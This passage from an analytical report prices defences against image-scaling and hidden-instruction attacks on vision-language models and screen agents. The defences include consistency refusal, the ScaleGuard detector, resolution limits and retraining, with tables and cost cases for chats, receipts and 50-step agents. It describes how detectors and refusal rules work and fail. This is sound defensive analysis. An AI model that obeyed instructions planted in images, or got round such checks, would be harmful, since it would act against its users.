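A system can also refuse to answer whenever its answers to altered copies disagree. Rosenfeld and colleagues give enough figures to price this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on simple questions about photographs. Per 100 questions, the results would be roughly:

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Refuse if any change to the image alters the answer | 62 | 9 | 29 |
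| Refuse if any image change, rewording or translation alters it | 39 | 4 | 57 |

Refusing to answer whenever an altered image changes the model's answer discards about 16 right answers to avoid about 13 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The check also needs 27 altered copies of each picture, and most of the alterations, such as shifts and added text, do not involve resizing.

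Using a single extra copy takes much less compute. When Rosenfeld and colleagues shrank document images to 90 percent of their size, 10 percent of the model's answers changed, so comparing its answers on the two copies would flag about one document question in ten. They don't report how many of those answers were wrong.

The rarer attacks are, the more false alarms a security detector raises for each attack it stops. Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack, and ScaleGuard rejects 40 percent of attack images, as it did in its first test. Suppose it also wrongly rejects 1 percent of clean images, a rate its tests were too small to rule out. Out of a million images, it would stop 40 of the 100 attacks and reject about 10,000 harmless images, or 250 for each attack it stopped.

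### Upload limits and retraining

The upload limits that Trail of Bits recommends can make small print illegible. On an A4 page reduced to 896 pixels tall, capitals in 10-point type are about 7 pixels high and those in 6-point footnotes about 4.5. Vohra and Xu's models needed about 4 to 6 pixels, so the main text would probably stay legible, but the footnotes might not.

Clean printed text needs little resolution. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) rendered text as images at 50, 100 and 200 dots per inch. At 50 dots per inch, Qwen2.5-VL-32B used about 104 image tokens and was 1.8 percent more accurate than when it received the same content as text. The comparison includes only cases where the model read the words correctly, so it excludes the misreadings that limiting resolution would cause.

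A resolution limit is harder to apply to medical images. On a chest X-ray 350 millimetres wide, a 1-millimetre gap spans about 9 pixels in a 3,000-pixel image but fewer than 3 in an 896-pixel one. The model may also need retraining at the new size. *The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that training at one resolution and using the model at another did more harm than using low resolution throughout. When half the training images were at lower resolution, performance on high-resolution images was only 1.0 percent worse on average than when training and use were both at native resolution.

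Retraining on many sizes of each image takes less compute than the number of copies suggests. For a square image, Qwen2.5-VL needs 10,400 tokens to cover all 12 Res-Bench sizes, 4.5 times as many as for the largest copy alone. Changing the network can add more training time, as with the alias-free vision transformer, which took seven times as long to train. But training happens once, whereas ScaleGuard's extra readings add computation for every image.

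### A chat, a stack of receipts and an agent

The same measure can cost much more in one product than in another. The table below assumes that every image measures 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. Moving from Anthropic's standard tier to its high-resolution tier raises the tokens per image from 1,560 to 2,691. The ten readings consist of one of the original image and one of each of nine smaller copies, three at half its size, three at a quarter and three at an eighth. Prices, instructions and transcripts are the same as before.

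| Extra cost | One image in a chat | 10,000 receipts | An agent task with 50 screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher resolution | $0.002 | $23 | $2.88 |
| Ten readings of each new image | $0.03 | $270 | $1.35 |

Higher resolution adds a lot of computation for agents because many of them resend all their earlier screenshots at every step, as Abhyankar and colleagues explain. Over 50 steps, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 screenshots. Storing the results of earlier processing would reduce this computation. Dropping old screenshots would too, though the agent may then lose information it needs.

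For a chat assistant, delay matters much more than money, which hardly matters at all. *Exstill* points out that a person reads the answer as it arrives, so the wait for the first word matters most, and ten security readings would have to finish before that word could appear. Refusals cause fairly little trouble because the user can crop the picture or send a larger one. Higher resolution and a preview of the model's copy of the picture therefore suit a chat assistant better than repeated readings.

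A document reader that runs overnight has time to read each document several times. In their study of errors that consistency tests miss, Khanbayov and Kurban ran a 7B model on up to 12 versions of each chart, using about three seconds of GPU time per chart. Having people check the results costs more: if a comparison flags 10 percent of 10,000 receipts and each check takes 30 seconds, the checking takes more than eight hours. That may still cost less than entering wrong totals in a company's accounts.

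Agents are the hardest case because costs and false alarms accumulate over many steps. Higher resolution adds $2.88 over 50 steps, which is more than the average total cost per task ($2.43) of one of the two agents that Abhyankar and colleagues studied. If a detector wrongly rejects 1 percent of screenshots independently, it will interrupt 39 percent of harmless 50-step tasks at least once.

Visual errors are expensive for agents too. In 23 percent of that agent's failures, it chose the right action but kept clicking in the wrong place. One such loop lasted 18 steps, took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Abhyankar and colleagues don't link these errors to resizing, but reading the screen more accurately could save some of that time and money.

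An agent could run the ten readings only before sensitive actions, such as sending an email. With two such actions in a task, this would cost about 5 cents instead of $1.35, but it would miss an instruction the agent had read on an earlier page. Asking the user to confirm both actions would cover that case too and require no extra readings.
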